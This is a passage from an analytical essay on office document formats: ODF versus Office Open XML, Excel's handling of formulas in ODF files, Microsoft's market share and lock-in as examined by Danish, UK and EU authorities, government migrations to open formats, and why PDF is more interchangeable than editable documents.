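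Linux Magazine's *Fraunhofer Institute on OOXML und ODF* called the results of a study of conversion between ODF and Office Open XML "rather sobering". Simple documents could convert well, but converting a document from ODF to Office Open XML and back without any change was close to impossible. The problems came partly from ambiguities in the standards and partly from extensions that the standards allowed. The study did not test actual programs, which could add further errors. Microsoft helped with the study and may have paid for part of it, but the finding does not favor Microsoft's format, and ISO's experts later reached much the same view.

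Those experts published a technical report in 2011 that rated how well each feature translates between the formats. The Library of Congress singles out tables inside tables, forms, tracked changes and the numbering of nested lists as problems. Word's themes, which set the colours and fonts of a whole document, have no equivalent in ODF. These are ordinary features. Two law firms negotiating a contract, for example, might well use tracked changes and nested numbering in the same document, and a wrong clause number could matter a great deal. Most differences after conversion are much less serious, such as changed spacing or a moved page break.

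### The missing spreadsheet formulas

Spreadsheets did turn out worse. On 28 April 2009 Microsoft released service pack 2 for Office 2007, which could open and save ODF without a plug-in. Robertson (2009), in *Following Through on Our Commitment to Interoperability*, presented it as evidence of Microsoft's commitment to working with other suppliers' products. Weir tested it and found that when Excel opened an ODF spreadsheet from another program, it discarded the formulas and kept only the last values they had produced. Linux Magazine's *Rob Weir's Doubt* quotes him calling the result "a mere 'table of numbers'". A budget opened this way would look correct, but its total would not update when someone changed a figure.

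Formulas were also lost when other programs opened ODF files saved by Excel. In an ODF file, each formula should start with a prefix, called a namespace, that identifies the rules it follows. Excel used its own prefix, msoxl, which OpenOffice.org and other ODF programs did not use. Weir, whose employer, IBM, sold a rival suite, blamed Microsoft and hinted on his blog that incompetence was the kinder explanation, ITBusiness.ca reported.

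Mahugh answered in Microsoft's *1 + 2 = 1?* that the company had followed ODF 1.1, the approved version of the standard, which contained no formula language. To show why this mattered, he added a cell containing the number 1 to a cell containing a 2 formatted as text. Symphony gave 3 and OpenOffice.org gave 1 from the same file. Excel therefore ignored any formula whose prefix it did not recognize. Mahugh argued that users would notice if a spreadsheet stopped recalculating, but might not notice a wrong total until much later.

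Mahugh was right about the gap in ODF 1.1, but the remedy was far too broad. Excel dropped every formula from the other programs, including sums of ordinary numbers on which they all agreed. It could have kept the formulas and displayed a warning. Mahugh pointed users who accepted the risk to free plug-ins, including one that supported several of the rival prefixes, so the technical problem could clearly be solved. Microsoft's own standard had a similar gap. The passage Mahugh quoted from it shows that it also let each program decide how to turn text into a number.

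ODF 1.2, which OASIS approved in September 2011, filled most of the gap with a common formula language called OpenFormula. A spreadsheet has to use it to conform fully, as Dennis Hamilton explained on a LibreOffice mailing list that month. Programs could still differ on sums like Mahugh's. The 2009 draft let each program decide how to convert text, and advised against relying on that conversion in portable spreadsheets.

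Office 2013 could save files as ODF 1.2, but without tracked changes. In May 2024, Microsoft 365 began to save ODF files as version 1.4 by default (Microsoft, 2024), although OASIS did not approve that version until October 2025. In 2009, by contrast, Microsoft had given the draft status of OpenFormula as a reason not to use it. Microsoft still warns in *Learn about file formats* that people who save Office files as ODF sometimes lose content, and it recommends its own formats.

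### What Office saves today

Strict, the version without the old features, never became the normal format. Word still saves Transitional files by default, and the first version of Office that could write Strict at all was Office 2013, according to Antenna House's *What is Office Open XML (OOXML)?*

Word 2013 and later versions let users save a file as a "Strict Open XML Document", which the Office Watch site describes as the ISO format without Microsoft's extras. The Document Foundation wrote in *Microsoft's Formats Are the Real Cancer Redmond Blamed on FOSS* (FOSS Force, July 2026) that Microsoft had put Strict at the bottom of the Save As menu and removed it from some versions.

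Using Strict also required everyone who handled a document to have the right software. If a colleague edited a Strict document in Office 2010, with Microsoft's converter installed, the program saved it as Transitional. The extension stayed .docx, so neither person was likely to notice. Vignoli tried Strict in Excel 2013 and, after ordinary saving and reopening, found wrong dates in the spreadsheet and no error message.

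Rival developers did not adopt Strict either. In February 2017 the Library of Congress created new documents in Google Docs and LibreOffice, and both programs saved them as Transitional, even when they used none of the old features. Its staff knew of no word processor outside Microsoft that could write Strict. The rivals had good reason not to adopt it, since their customers mostly exchanged files with Word users. Svante Schubert, who worked on the ODF standard, said on the Commission's site that a developer could implement every mandatory feature of Office Open XML and still fail to handle most of the documents in use.

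Microsoft publishes a lot of information about how Office differs from the standard. Its *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Standards Support* links to notes on where Office is "known to vary from or extend the specification", and to separate specifications for additions such as reactions to comments and tasks inside documents. Editors at a software directory counted the revisions of the notes for TrustList's *When a file format moves faster than its standard*. Microsoft published 57 versions between December 2009 and August 2026, about one every three and a half months, and classed 28 as major. The current text of the standard's main part dates from 2016.

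The count does not measure how far Office has drifted from the standard, because a revision may only explain an existing difference more clearly. TrustList calls such a gap normal, since software companies should not have to wait for a committee before adding a feature. That is reasonable, and rivals are much better off with the notes than without them. But rivals still have to keep up with whatever Office writes, which Microsoft alone decides.

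### Did Microsoft make the format complex on purpose?

The Document Foundation believes that it did. OSnews quotes a July 2025 article in which Vignoli accuses Microsoft of "artificial complexity", citing deeply nested tags, confusing names and dozens or even hundreds of optional elements. He admits that the format has documentation, which runs to more than 8,000 pages.

The other explanation is that the format has to carry decades of old features. Its stated goal includes faithfully representing documents made with Microsoft Office from Office 97 to Office 2008 (ISO/IEC, 2016). Joel on Software explains that Word's programmers assumed only Word would read its earlier binary files, so they did whatever ran fastest and took the least code. Later versions had to keep supporting the results, including features that hardly anyone used. Joel Spolsky estimated that a complete clone of Word and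 Excel would take thousands of years of programmers' work.

Some of the critics' own examples fit this explanation better than theirs. Schubert complained that Office Open XML has three different table formats, one each for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but attributed this to three departments working separately. A reader of OSnews who had edited Excel files by hand found that a cell containing text stores only the text's position in a long shared list, so adding or removing an entry can mean changing references in every sheet. The reader took this to mean that Microsoft had just rewritten its old binary files in XML. A company in a hurry would do that, even though it is inconvenient for outsiders.

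Shah and Kesan's results do not suggest that the complexity of .docx stopped rival programs from reading it either, at least for basic documents. WordPerfect and TextEdit read .docx almost as well as they read ODF, whose specification was a fraction of the length. However, the five test documents were simple and could easily have missed the most complex parts of the format.

Removing the old features would still have left developers with a long specification to implement. Part 1, which they need for both Strict and Transitional, is 5,024 pages long in the 2016 edition, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue. Part 4, which covers what Transitional adds, was 1,464 pages long in the edition that the Commission's article describes. Michael Meeks, a LibreOffice developer, said that even Strict would require his colleagues to recreate huge amounts of detail from Microsoft Office.

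Much of the complexity is therefore historical, and the charge that Microsoft added it to obstruct rivals remains unproven. Microsoft can, however, change the default format. Old files may need Transitional, but Word still uses it by default for new documents in 2026, which have no old features to preserve.

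## Did customers become freer to leave Microsoft Office?

In 2006 the Danish parliament told the government to base public IT on open standards. From January 2008 government agencies had to accept text documents in both ODF and Office Open XML, and any new office suite had to support at least one of them. Before deciding whether to make one format compulsory, parliament asked the Danish Competition Authority how the choice would affect the market. The authority's report, *The market for office software* (2009), mostly explains why so few customers left Microsoft.

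The authority estimated that Microsoft had at least 90% of office-suite licences, in Denmark and worldwide. Microsoft had held that position for years, although OpenOffice.org cost nothing. Customers switched suppliers much less often than in other markets, and those who did switch usually kept a few Microsoft licences.

The authority also asked a selection of enterprise customers what mattered when they chose a suite. Quality and total price came first, but 60–70% also named technical and practical matters: how the suite worked with their other IT systems, converting and exchanging documents, and retraining staff. Of these, an open file format directly helps only with converting and exchanging documents.

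August 2009 was too early to judge the standards by their results, since ISO had published Microsoft's format only nine months before. In December 2007 the authority had proposed something closer to a test, which would have examined competition when the standards came into use and again just under a year later. Parliament's IT spokesmen were not convinced and asked for a study of other problems, so the resulting study described lock-in well but did not measure whether open formats had reduced it.

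### Macros, linked systems and discounts

The authority hired a consultancy, Devoteam, to look for "bindings", meaning anything that discourages or prevents a customer from changing suites. Some bindings were technical. Customers who switched had to rewrite their macros and convert their templates. They also lost some of the functions that connected Microsoft Office to SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing shared documents.

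The links to specialist software mattered more. A local authority's case-handling system, for instance, may open Word, fill in a template with a citizen's details and file the finished letter. The makers of such systems mostly linked them only to Office, because it ran on more than 90% of business PCs and their customers asked for nothing else. Devoteam concluded that a customer who had made full use of these links could not in practice replace Office.

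Devoteam thought Microsoft Office was harder to leave than its rivals because it had more users, not because it was technically more binding. A company with hundreds of OpenOffice.org macros would have much the same trouble leaving OpenOffice.org. But the number of Office users gave other software companies a reason to build for Office first, which is an indirect network effect. A published document format does little about this, because a case-handling system needs a program it can control as well as a file it can read. Devoteam suggested an open standard for macros and pointed to Norway, which had set up funds to pay for links between specialist systems and other suites.

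Contracts also tied customers to Office. Microsoft sold about two thirds of all office suites in Denmark under agreements for organisations, which usually ran for two or three years. Many included a subscription to new versions, at 29% of the suite's price per year. At that rate, subscribing was cheaper than buying each new version only if the customer upgraded at least about every three and a half years. A customer who let the subscription lapse had to buy a new licence before subscribing again.

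The discounts could also make it expensive to leave gradually. Under one type of agreement, an office suite earned the customer two points a year and an upgrade subscription earned two more. The discount rose at 4,000, 10,000 and 25,000 points. A hypothetical company with 2,500 PCs, each with a suite and a subscription, would have exactly 10,000 points if it made no other purchases that counted. If it moved 500 people to OpenOffice.org, it would drop to 8,000 points, lose a discount level at the next yearly review, and pay more for each of the 2,000 suites it kept.

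The most common type, the Enterprise agreement, may have been worse for such a company. Its price depended on how many PCs the customer had, not how many copies of Office it used, so a partial move might have saved nothing until the contract ended. Microsoft gave a further discount to customers who also bought its systems and server software.

Microsoft told the authority that customers could and often did buy each product separately, and that it calculated volume discounts for each category independently. Devoteam found no similar terms in the agreements for Apple's, Zoho's or OpenOffice.org's suites. That comparison is a little unfair because a supplier can't offer volume discounts on a free suite.

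### Why the authority recommended both formats

The authority advised parliament not to choose between ODF and Office Open XML. It recommended that public bodies buy suites that supported either format and could accept text documents in both.

Requiring only Office Open XML would have excluded every supplier except Microsoft, at least for a while, because no other suite yet used it as a working format. Requiring only ODF would have let the same suites compete as accepting both formats, since Office could now save ODF as well. It would not have solved the problems with exchanging documents, though. Devoteam found that even suites built around ODF did not exchange files with each other well enough.

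The argument about ODF is weaker than it looks. If the same suites would compete with or without an ODF rule, that is a reason to be indifferent to the rule. The argument also leaves out the possibility that the rule would slowly move the files people exchange to a format Microsoft did not control. The authority's other reasons were better. Both standards were new, and a country that backed the losing one could waste a lot of money. Denmark also had little power to pick the winner, because its public sector bought about 10% of the office suites sold in the country and about 0.2% of those sold worldwide.

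The authority acknowledged that accepting both formats had a drawback. Office 2007 with service pack 2 was the only suite that could edit and save both, although it discarded the formulas in other programs' ODF spreadsheets. A cautious buyer who expected to receive both formats therefore had a new reason to choose Microsoft. In the short run, having two open standards may have strengthened Microsoft's position, even though open standards were supposed to make customers freer to leave.

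### Governments that tried to move

The UK government went further than the Danish authority advised. In July 2014 it chose ODF for documents that officials edit together, and PDF or web pages for documents that people only read. But the rule covered only files, and Word can save ODF, so a department could comply fully without replacing Office.

Microsoft remains very strong in the UK public sector. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the UK's competition regulator that public bodies spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024/25, and that 98% of English councils use its products as standard. The provider has a commercial interest in the regulator's inquiry, and the £1.9 billion covers far more than Word. The 2014 rule applied to central government, not to councils. These figures suggest that the rule did not cause a general move away from Microsoft, but they don't show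 how many departments obeyed it.

Munich changed its programs as well as its files. The city council voted in 2003 to replace Windows and Office with Linux and OpenOffice.org, and by 2013 about 15,000 PCs had switched. The city's own programmers wrote a tool called WollMux to manage its letter templates and forms, the kind of work Devoteam had in mind. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Politics played a large part in both votes, so neither is strong evidence about file formats. But Munich decided to leave Office two years before OASIS approved ODF and five years before ISO approved Microsoft's format, so a determined customer did not need to wait for a standard.

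The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a better example of a customer using the standards to leave. In 2024 it decided to move about 30,000 government PCs to LibreOffice and ODF. By its own account, nearly 80% of workplaces outside its tax offices had switched by the end of 2025. Most of the remaining staff still needed Word or Excel because specialist programs depended on them.

German federal policy now also favours ODF. Vignoli (2026), in *Why ODF is the only document format compatible with digital sovereignty*, writes that the Deutschland-Stack, the federal framework for public IT, requires ODF for documents along with PDF/UA, a form of PDF designed for people with disabilities. The IT Planning Council, in which the federal government and the states coordinate their computing, has also committed to ODF. These policies guide the choices of a very large customer, but as the UK rule showed,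 a government can adopt a format policy without replacing its installed software.

Other governments have taken steps similar to Germany's. Taiwan has required ODF for government documents since January 2015, and Brazil has required federal bodies to follow a framework of open standards since 2005. Vignoli notes that governments used to justify leaving proprietary suites mainly by the money they would save, and now talk more about independence from foreign suppliers. A government that values independence highly may switch even if conversion, retraining and new integrations cost more than it will save on licences. If more governments leave Office in the next few years, better file formats may be only a small part of the reason.

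### The Danish ministry's pilot

Sixteen years after the competition study, Denmark's digitalisation ministry tested working without Word. The pilot began on 19 June 2025 with 38 volunteers, who used Collabora, an open-source suite built on LibreOffice. The Danish company cBrain connected Collabora to F2, the system in which the ministry's staff already wrote and filed their documents. Some early news stories said that the whole ministry was abandoning Microsoft. Rudra (2026), in *Denmark’s Collabora Pilot Was Never The Microsoft Replacement*, corrects that claim, including in his own site's headline, and notes that the ministry had described the project as a test from the start.

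The volunteers ran into trouble almost at once, according to internal emails obtained by the Danish magazine Ingeniøren and described in TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026). Within an hour of getting access, one tester asked how to hide a long list of text styles that her Word templates had kept out of sight. Collabora also lacked Georgia, the font those templates used. After cBrain added it, random letters turned bold and stray line breaks kept appearing. A few files from the finance ministry opened blank, and the keyboard shortcut for printing printed the whole window instead of the document. Other testers complained that tracked changes were hard to accept.

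Even a perfect document standard, perfectly followed, would have prevented only some of the volunteers' complaints. The blank files and style problems probably came from the file format, since they arose when one program opened documents made for another. The missing font was a licensing and installation problem, and the printing fault came from the way Collabora ran inside another program's window.

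The ministry planned to evaluate the pilot. It scheduled a workshop for October 2025, and an internal memo listed four possible outcomes, from full adoption to a finding that Collabora was not mature enough. The ministry then decided to continue the pilot into 2026, and the formal evaluation never took place. Nobody at the ministry uses Collabora today, and it has no plans to bring the software back.

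The ministry's press officer told Ingeniøren that the general election had interrupted the project. Collabora attributes the pilot's end to the reorganisation that followed in June 2026, when the new government merged the ministry into another one and left the pilot without a host ministry. The two explanations are fairly easy to reconcile, since the election produced the government that carried out the merger, though Rudra treats them as different causes.

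Collabora also says that it fixed the faults testers had reported, at its own expense, and that the first phase worked. A manager at cBrain called the bugs normal for a pilot. Both companies were defending their own products, and without an evaluation nobody can check whether the volunteers would have agreed. One volunteer had written in September that she was going grey over the time she spent fixing styles. It is fair to conclude that 38 people found real faults in a new suite, though many may have been temporary, and that the ministry stopped for other reasons before it learned whether the rest of its staff could switch.

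Government projects to adopt open-source software continue, some small and some large. Since December 2025, fewer than ten employees of the Danish Road Safety Authority have used PCs with an open-source setup from the government's IT agency. Any of the 166 organisations that the agency serves should be able to order the setup after its next release, in February 2027. Switzerland is spending millions to move federal PCs from Microsoft 365, the subscription that now includes Office, to an open-source suite called openDesk.

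### A rival that saves .docx by default

A customer can stop using Microsoft Office but keep using its file formats. Euro-Office, an open-source suite whose backers promote it as a way for Europe to depend less on foreign software, makes this easy. In November 2026, its desktop app offered new documents only as .docx, .xlsx, .pptx or PDF. It could save files as ODF, but it listed that format third and had no setting to make it the default (Vignoli, *Euro-Office and the default format*, 2026).

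The reason seems to be the network effect that kept FN Manufacturing on Word twenty years earlier. Vignoli, whose foundation backs the competing LibreOffice, accepts that people receive files in Microsoft's formats every day and will not adopt a suite that handles them badly. Using those formats by default saves them trouble. Nextcloud, which offers the app, presents Euro-Office as its choice for compatibility with Microsoft's formats and Collabora as its choice for ODF. Since Nextcloud can evidently supply either, Vignoli considers the default a marketing decision rather than a technical limit.

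He objects that most users never change a default, so public bodies that adopt Euro-Office will keep producing the files they wanted to get away from. He calls the result "Microsoft sovereignty on your own server". He is partly right, because Microsoft still decides what files Office produces, and Euro-Office's developers will have to keep up with its changes. But the customer has stopped paying Microsoft for a word processor and can move to a third suite that reads .docx, which is much of what a customer wants from being free to leave. The lack of a setting is harder to defend, since an administrator whose government requires ODF would have to rely on every employee choosing it manually.

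### Microsoft's share since 2009

Competition authorities have continued to find that Microsoft dominates the market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the company's business software on 14 May 2026. Its *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* puts Microsoft's share of the world market for productivity suites at 80–90% in 2022 and several years before that. It also cites a 2025 European Commission decision on a narrower market, suites delivered over the internet to professional users. The Commission preliminarily estimated Microsoft's share of that market at 70–80% or more since at least 2017.

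These numbers do not show a decline from Denmark's 90%, because the Danish authority estimated licences, while the CMA used several measures and the Commission defined a narrower market. Microsoft may have lost some market share, particularly to browser-based suites, but by any of these measures most customers stayed.

Their reasons for staying also seem similar to earlier ones. In an earlier CMA inquiry into cloud computing, almost all the Microsoft 365 customers who gave evidence said that other suites could do less and that switching would bring problems such as retraining and lost compatibility or integration with other software. They also wanted to use the same product as other companies. The Commission added that Microsoft's contracts with large customers typically last three years, as Devoteam had found in Denmark.

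Customers who stay can still benefit from an open format if the threat of leaving keeps the price down. The CMA has some evidence that it doesn't. It estimates that Microsoft earned very high margins on its "Productivity and Business Processes" division from 2021 to 2025, and takes this to suggest that customers have limited bargaining power. This evidence is indirect at best, because the division includes LinkedIn and other products besides Office, and nobody knows what Microsoft would have charged if its formats had stayed closed.

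Microsoft (2026) denies that customers are stuck. It told the CMA that Google Workspace, LibreOffice, Zoho and others compete strongly with Office, and that it has to win its customers again at every renewal. It also cited the 48% of customers at Okta, a login management company, who use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. This shows that large organisations can mix suppliers. But a company that pays for both suites has not left Microsoft, and may be paying twice because it can't leave. Okta's customers are also an unusual sample, since they have already chosen a rival to Microsoft's login software.

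In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The label does not require a finding of wrongdoing. The CMA published responses on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including commercial practices and the advantages of integration.

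The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) gives much less space to file formats than to bundles, default settings, cloud licences and the technical links between products. On formats, the CMA asks how changes affect other suppliers and whether Microsoft's control of de facto standards keeps rivals out. The CMA has also hired a firm to interview UK customers about their alternatives and their ability to switch, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). Those interviews may be better evidence than any market share of whether customers became freer to leave Office.

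In its 2025 case, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission objected that Microsoft tied Teams, its program for meetings and messages, to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft agreed to sell its suites without Teams at a suitably lower price, to make rival programs work better with its products, and to let customers take their data out of Teams. Microsoft has applied these commitments worldwide, though UK authorities cannot enforce them.

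### What would have happened without the standards?

Nobody can compare this history with one in which Microsoft's formats stayed closed, so the next best test is to ask which developments depended on the standards.

Developers had begun making other programs read Microsoft's files without the help of open standards. OpenOffice.org and WordPerfect already handled .doc well in Shah and Kesan's tests, and Munich left Office before there was a standard to rely on. Microsoft published its old binary specifications in February 2008, before ISO had approved Office Open XML and while the European Commission was putting pressure on the company. Microsoft would therefore probably have published some documentation for .docx even if ISO had voted no. ISO approval added an official status that governments recognised, which helped Microsoft at least as much as its rivals.

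The success of Google Docs is hard to reconcile with the idea that open formats drive competition. The CMA names Google's suite as the nearest competitor to Microsoft's, and even Microsoft says that large companies and public bodies have adopted it widely. Yet in 2009 the Danish Competition Authority listed it among the suites whose working format was not based on an open standard, and it did poorly in Shah and Kesan's tests of both ODF and .doc. At the time, Google had only just announced that users could upload Office Open XML files. Early users presumably chose Google Docs for other reasons, such as that it was free and ran in any browser without installation.

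The market shares loosely fit this explanation. Microsoft's share appears to be somewhat lower among web-based suites than among all suites, as one would expect if the web did more than the file format to help rivals enter the market. The difference could equally come from how the two authorities defined the markets. The standards may also have helped Google later, because a business that moves to Google Docs brings years of .docx files with it, and reading them would have taken more guesswork without a specification. Google could have paid for that extra work, but LibreOffice and smaller suppliers would have found it much harder, so they probably got most of the benefit of publication.

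Price explains less than one might expect. Free suites were available throughout, and in 2009 they had barely dented Microsoft's share.

Bundling is a better explanation for why customers stayed. When an organisation buys Word in the same package as its email, meetings and security software, replacing Word alone may save almost nothing, and replacing the whole package means several migrations at once, whatever the document format. Microsoft answers that customers can buy the main parts separately and that small organisations like the convenience of a single supplier. Both points may be true, but that convenience also makes it harder for a rival word processor to compete.

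The Document Foundation puts more of the blame on formats. In July 2026 it said that Microsoft's XML formats were hampering migration projects, as Hale (2026) reports in *LibreOffice says Microsoft 'lock-in' with Office files is hurting users*. The blank files and broken styles in Denmark partly support that. But if formats were the main obstacle, we would expect customers who got past the conversion problems to leave Office completely. In Schleswig-Holstein they mostly have, and the remaining users keep Office because a specialist program requires Word or Excel.

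## Why is PDF more interchangeable than editable documents?

People rarely worry about which program a colleague will use to open a PDF, but a contract sent as a .docx file may arrive with its page breaks moved or its clauses misnumbered. Most of this difference comes from what the two kinds of file record. Their origins and standardization don't explain it, because each format started at a single company and has a published specification and ISO approval.

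### One paragraph in two formats

Suppose a contract has one short clause, set in a narrow column. In a .docx file it looks roughly like this:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t>The customer shall pay each invoice within thirty days of its date.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

A Word file records the text and where each paragraph starts and ends, but not where the lines break. Word calculates the line breaks whenever someone opens the file, using the column width, the width of each letter and its own spacing rules. LibreOffice uses different spacing rules, so it may break the lines in different places.

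A PDF records the answer:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
72 700 Td
14 TL
(The customer shall pay each invoice within) '
(thirty days of its date.) '
ET
```

F1 is a 12-point font listed elsewhere in the file. PDF measures a page in units of 1/72 of an inch, so the third line sets a starting point one inch from the left edge and nearly ten inches up the page. The fourth sets the line spacing, and each apostrophe moves down a line and draws the text in parentheses. These commands date from Adobe's first published PDF specification, *Portable Document Format Reference Manual* (Bienz and Cohn, 1993), which was written for outside developers. Any program that follows them will put "thirty" in the same place.

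A paper from the mid-1990s, *Electronic Document Interchange and Distribution Based on the Portable Document Format*, calls editable documents "revisable form" and files like PDFs "final form". It points out that two programs can lay out a revisable document differently even if the formatting rules are sent with it, because the rules always leave some decisions to the reader's software. These differences matter to lawyers and governments, who cite documents by page and line number.

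A missing font could still spoil a PDF, since substitute letters of the wrong width would overlap or leave gaps. Putting the fonts inside the file took a lot of space by 1993 standards. Bienz and Cohn estimated that four fonts could increase a two-page memo from 10 to 250 kilobytes. Adobe therefore stored one or two kilobytes of description for each ordinary font, including the width of every character, so that a viewer could imitate the original at the right size. Authors could also include the fonts themselves if they wanted an exact copy. Both methods keep the lines in place, whereas lines shifted in the Danish pilot when Word templates relied on Georgia.

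Writing a PDF viewer is still a lot of work. The ISO edition of the specification is about 750 pages long, close to the length of ODF's, and covers compression, colour, transparency and encryption. But each page has more or less one correct appearance, so a developer can tell when the viewer has displayed it correctly.

### From Adobe's format to ISO's

Adobe published the PDF specification from the start but decided every change to it until 2008. In a filing with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Adobe (2004) claimed copyright in PDF's data structures but let anyone write programs that read or wrote them, provided the programs made reasonable efforts to respect any restrictions an author had placed on a document. It also licensed eight patents without royalties, though only for software that complied with the specification, and one of the eight covered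 only software that produced PDFs. Massachusetts accepted PDF alongside ODF in 2005, even though Adobe still controlled the specification.

A year later, Adobe objected when Microsoft put a "Save as PDF" command in test versions of Office 2007. Customers had asked for one tens of thousands of times a month, according to kurtsh (2006), in *The battle to keep “Save as PDF” included Office 2007*, a blog post giving Microsoft's side. Adobe wanted Microsoft to take the command out of Office and charge for it, even though Apple, Sun, Corel and OpenOffice.org already gave PDF export away and an Adobe executive had told a Massachusetts senator that "no one needs permission from Adobe" to build a PDF product. David Heiner, a Microsoft lawyer, told eWeek that Adobe was alleging tying and predatory pricing, because a free command in Office would undercut the plug-ins that Adobe sold.

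Nearly all these details of Adobe's demands come from Microsoft. Chambers (2006), an Adobe employee, replied in *On Microsoft, PDF and the threat to open standards* that anyone could use PDF, but that a monopolist could not use Windows and Office to force its way into another market. He also expected Microsoft to neglect its PDF export while it promoted XPS, its own fixed-page format. That worry was reasonable given other companies' experience with Microsoft, but it is an odd argument for keeping PDF out of the world's most common office suite.

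Microsoft refused to charge for PDF export, but agreed to move both PDF and XPS export out of Office 2007 and into a free download. It also let computer makers leave XPS viewing and saving software out of Windows Vista, according to CITP Blog's *Adobe Scares Microsoft with Antitrust Threat?*. Adobe had tolerated free PDF export from several companies, but objected when Microsoft could give it to most of the world's offices.

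On 29 January 2007 Adobe (2007) announced that it would release PDF 1.7 for standardisation. ISO adopted Adobe's text through a fast-track process and published it on 1 July 2008 as ISO 32000-1. Davidson (2008), in *PDF 1.7 Now an ISO Standard*, described this as Adobe relinquishing control. This is true of the specification, because ISO would write future versions with Adobe as one participant among many.

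Adobe also gave up royalties on the patents that a PDF program needs. The public licence, which Adobe's Hardy (2011) quotes in *Adobe resolves patent questions on ISO 32000*, is free to everyone, though Adobe may withdraw it from a company that sues others over patents needed for compliant PDF software. The earlier notice in ISO's *Document management — Portable document format* (2008) had committed Adobe only to negotiating licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which can include a fee.

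Adobe kept its trademarks, its Acrobat business and a share of the copyright in the 2008 text. It also remained free to add features to its own products. Adobe's *PDF Reference* states that the company will not release a PDF 1.8 and that it is publishing a list of the features its new products support beyond the ISO standard. Microsoft does something similar with .docx, but Adobe's additions have caused less trouble, probably because a page of text and pictures seldom needs them.

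PDF 2.0, the first version written inside ISO, took about 30 experts nine years and came out in July 2017, according to the PDF Association's *ISO 32000-2 (PDF 2.0)* (2017). ISO owned the copyright and charged for the text, whereas Adobe had given its specifications away when it controlled the format. The association, an industry group, complains in *Sponsored ISO standards for PDF technology* that adoption lagged partly because many developers could not or would not pay. On 5 April 2023, almost six years after publication, it made PDF 2.0 free with money from Adobe and two other PDF companies, Apryse and Foxit (*Announcing no-cost access to the latest PDF standard*, 2023).

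### A narrower format with a public test

PDF can also carry encryption, scripts and video, which an archive may be unable to open in fifty years. In 2005 ISO published PDF/A, a restricted version for long-term storage that bans encryption and requires every font to be inside the file. Such restrictions are only useful if someone can check them. ISO 32000-1 explicitly leaves out methods for checking whether a file or viewer conforms. Bitsgalore's *Why PDF/A validation matters, even if you don't have PDF/A* (2015) called the lack of reliable tools for testing full PDF "a major limitation".

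For PDF/A, a group of archiving organisations and software companies built a free checker called veraPDF, with European Union funding. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *veraPDF*, they went through the standard clause by clause, and for each requirement they wrote a rule that a computer could apply and made small test files that should pass or fail it. PDF developers had made 323 such files since 2008. *How veraPDF does PDF/A validation* (2015) estimated that filling the gaps would take 500 more, and the project ended up with over 1,500.

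Writing the tests also exposed ambiguous clauses. A PDF Association working group settled on one reading of each and published it, and some of its corrections went into the next part of PDF/A. Others maintain the public test files, but Adobe, which invented PDF, now checks its software against them too, according to Invest in Open Infrastructure.

Shah and Kesan found no complete test for ODF or Office Open XML, and by Rob Weir's estimate either would need many times more tests than PDF/A has test files. PDF/A mostly restricts features that another standard defines, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but this also made testing PDF/A feasible.

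The checker examines only files, so a file can pass every test and still look wrong in a faulty viewer. veraPDF has since added the machine-checkable rules of PDF/UA, the accessible version that Germany requires. A checker for general PDF arrived much later, when the developers released a first preview in 2023 for the format's 30th anniversary. It built on work that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had supported.

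### The forms that most programs could not open

One part of PDF, the XFA forms that Adobe added in 2003 with PDF 1.5, never became interchangeable. These forms grow as people fill them in. An invoice might need three lines or three thousand, so an XFA file contains a template, and the viewer has to compute the layout, as a word processor does, and create as many pages as the entries require.

Adobe published the XFA specification, but it ran to more than 1,500 pages and went through ten revisions, according to BFO's *XFA Forms* (2013). ISO 32000-1 included it by reference in a list of "indispensable" documents, so an international standard relied on a technology that only Adobe could change.

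Few other developers implemented XFA. Chrome's built-in viewer and mobile viewers do not support it, and PDF/A forbids it, according to Datalogics' *XFA Form Deprecation* (2026). IDRsolutions' *What are XFA forms* reports that people who open such a form in a browser often see only a request to wait. Both companies sell PDF software, and IDRsolutions sells a converter for these forms, so they have some reason to emphasize the problem. PDF 2.0 deprecated XFA, meaning that ISO now discourages its use. The standard, as quoted by Qoppa, calls XFA "a considerable departure from the fixed page model" and lets programs leave it out. Two years after the deprecation, The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) reported that XFA forms were still common.

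### Why PDF succeeded

Early publication of the specification is a better explanation than ISO approval, which cannot be the reason because at least four other suppliers were already writing PDFs two years before it. ANSI's *PDF 2.0* (2017) argues that if Adobe had not published the specification from 1993, PDF would be "just one of a dozen document formats". Publication surely helped outside developers, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because Adobe also published XFA, and OASIS published ODF, whose documents still lost features when opened in a second program.

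Adobe's business model may also explain the difference. Adobe gave away the program for reading PDFs and charged for the software that created them, as The Register's *Microsoft and Adobe get the lawyers out* (2006) noted. Each additional person who could read PDFs made the creation software more valuable, even if they used another company's viewer. Microsoft sold one program for both jobs, so a rival that could open Word files well threatened its sales. This explains Adobe's generosity towards other viewers and its anger over Office 2007. It doesn't explain why XFA worked mainly in Adobe's own software, since Adobe had much the same incentives there.

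XFA is the best evidence that the narrow task matters, because it had the same company, free reader and published specification behind it as ordinary PDF. The main difference was that the program had to lay out the pages itself. The comparison is imperfect because XFA came ten years later and changed often, and far fewer people needed it, so developers had less reason to support it.

Having a narrow task was not enough to make a format popular. Several other fixed-page formats, including Envoy and Common Ground, competed with PDF in the 1990s and lost. PDF spread slowly while Adobe charged for the reader, and did better once the reader was free and the web gave people a reason to send documents to strangers. The fixed page explains why a PDF looks the same in different programs, but the published specification and the free reader probably explain why people use PDF rather than Envoy.

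### Editing a finished page

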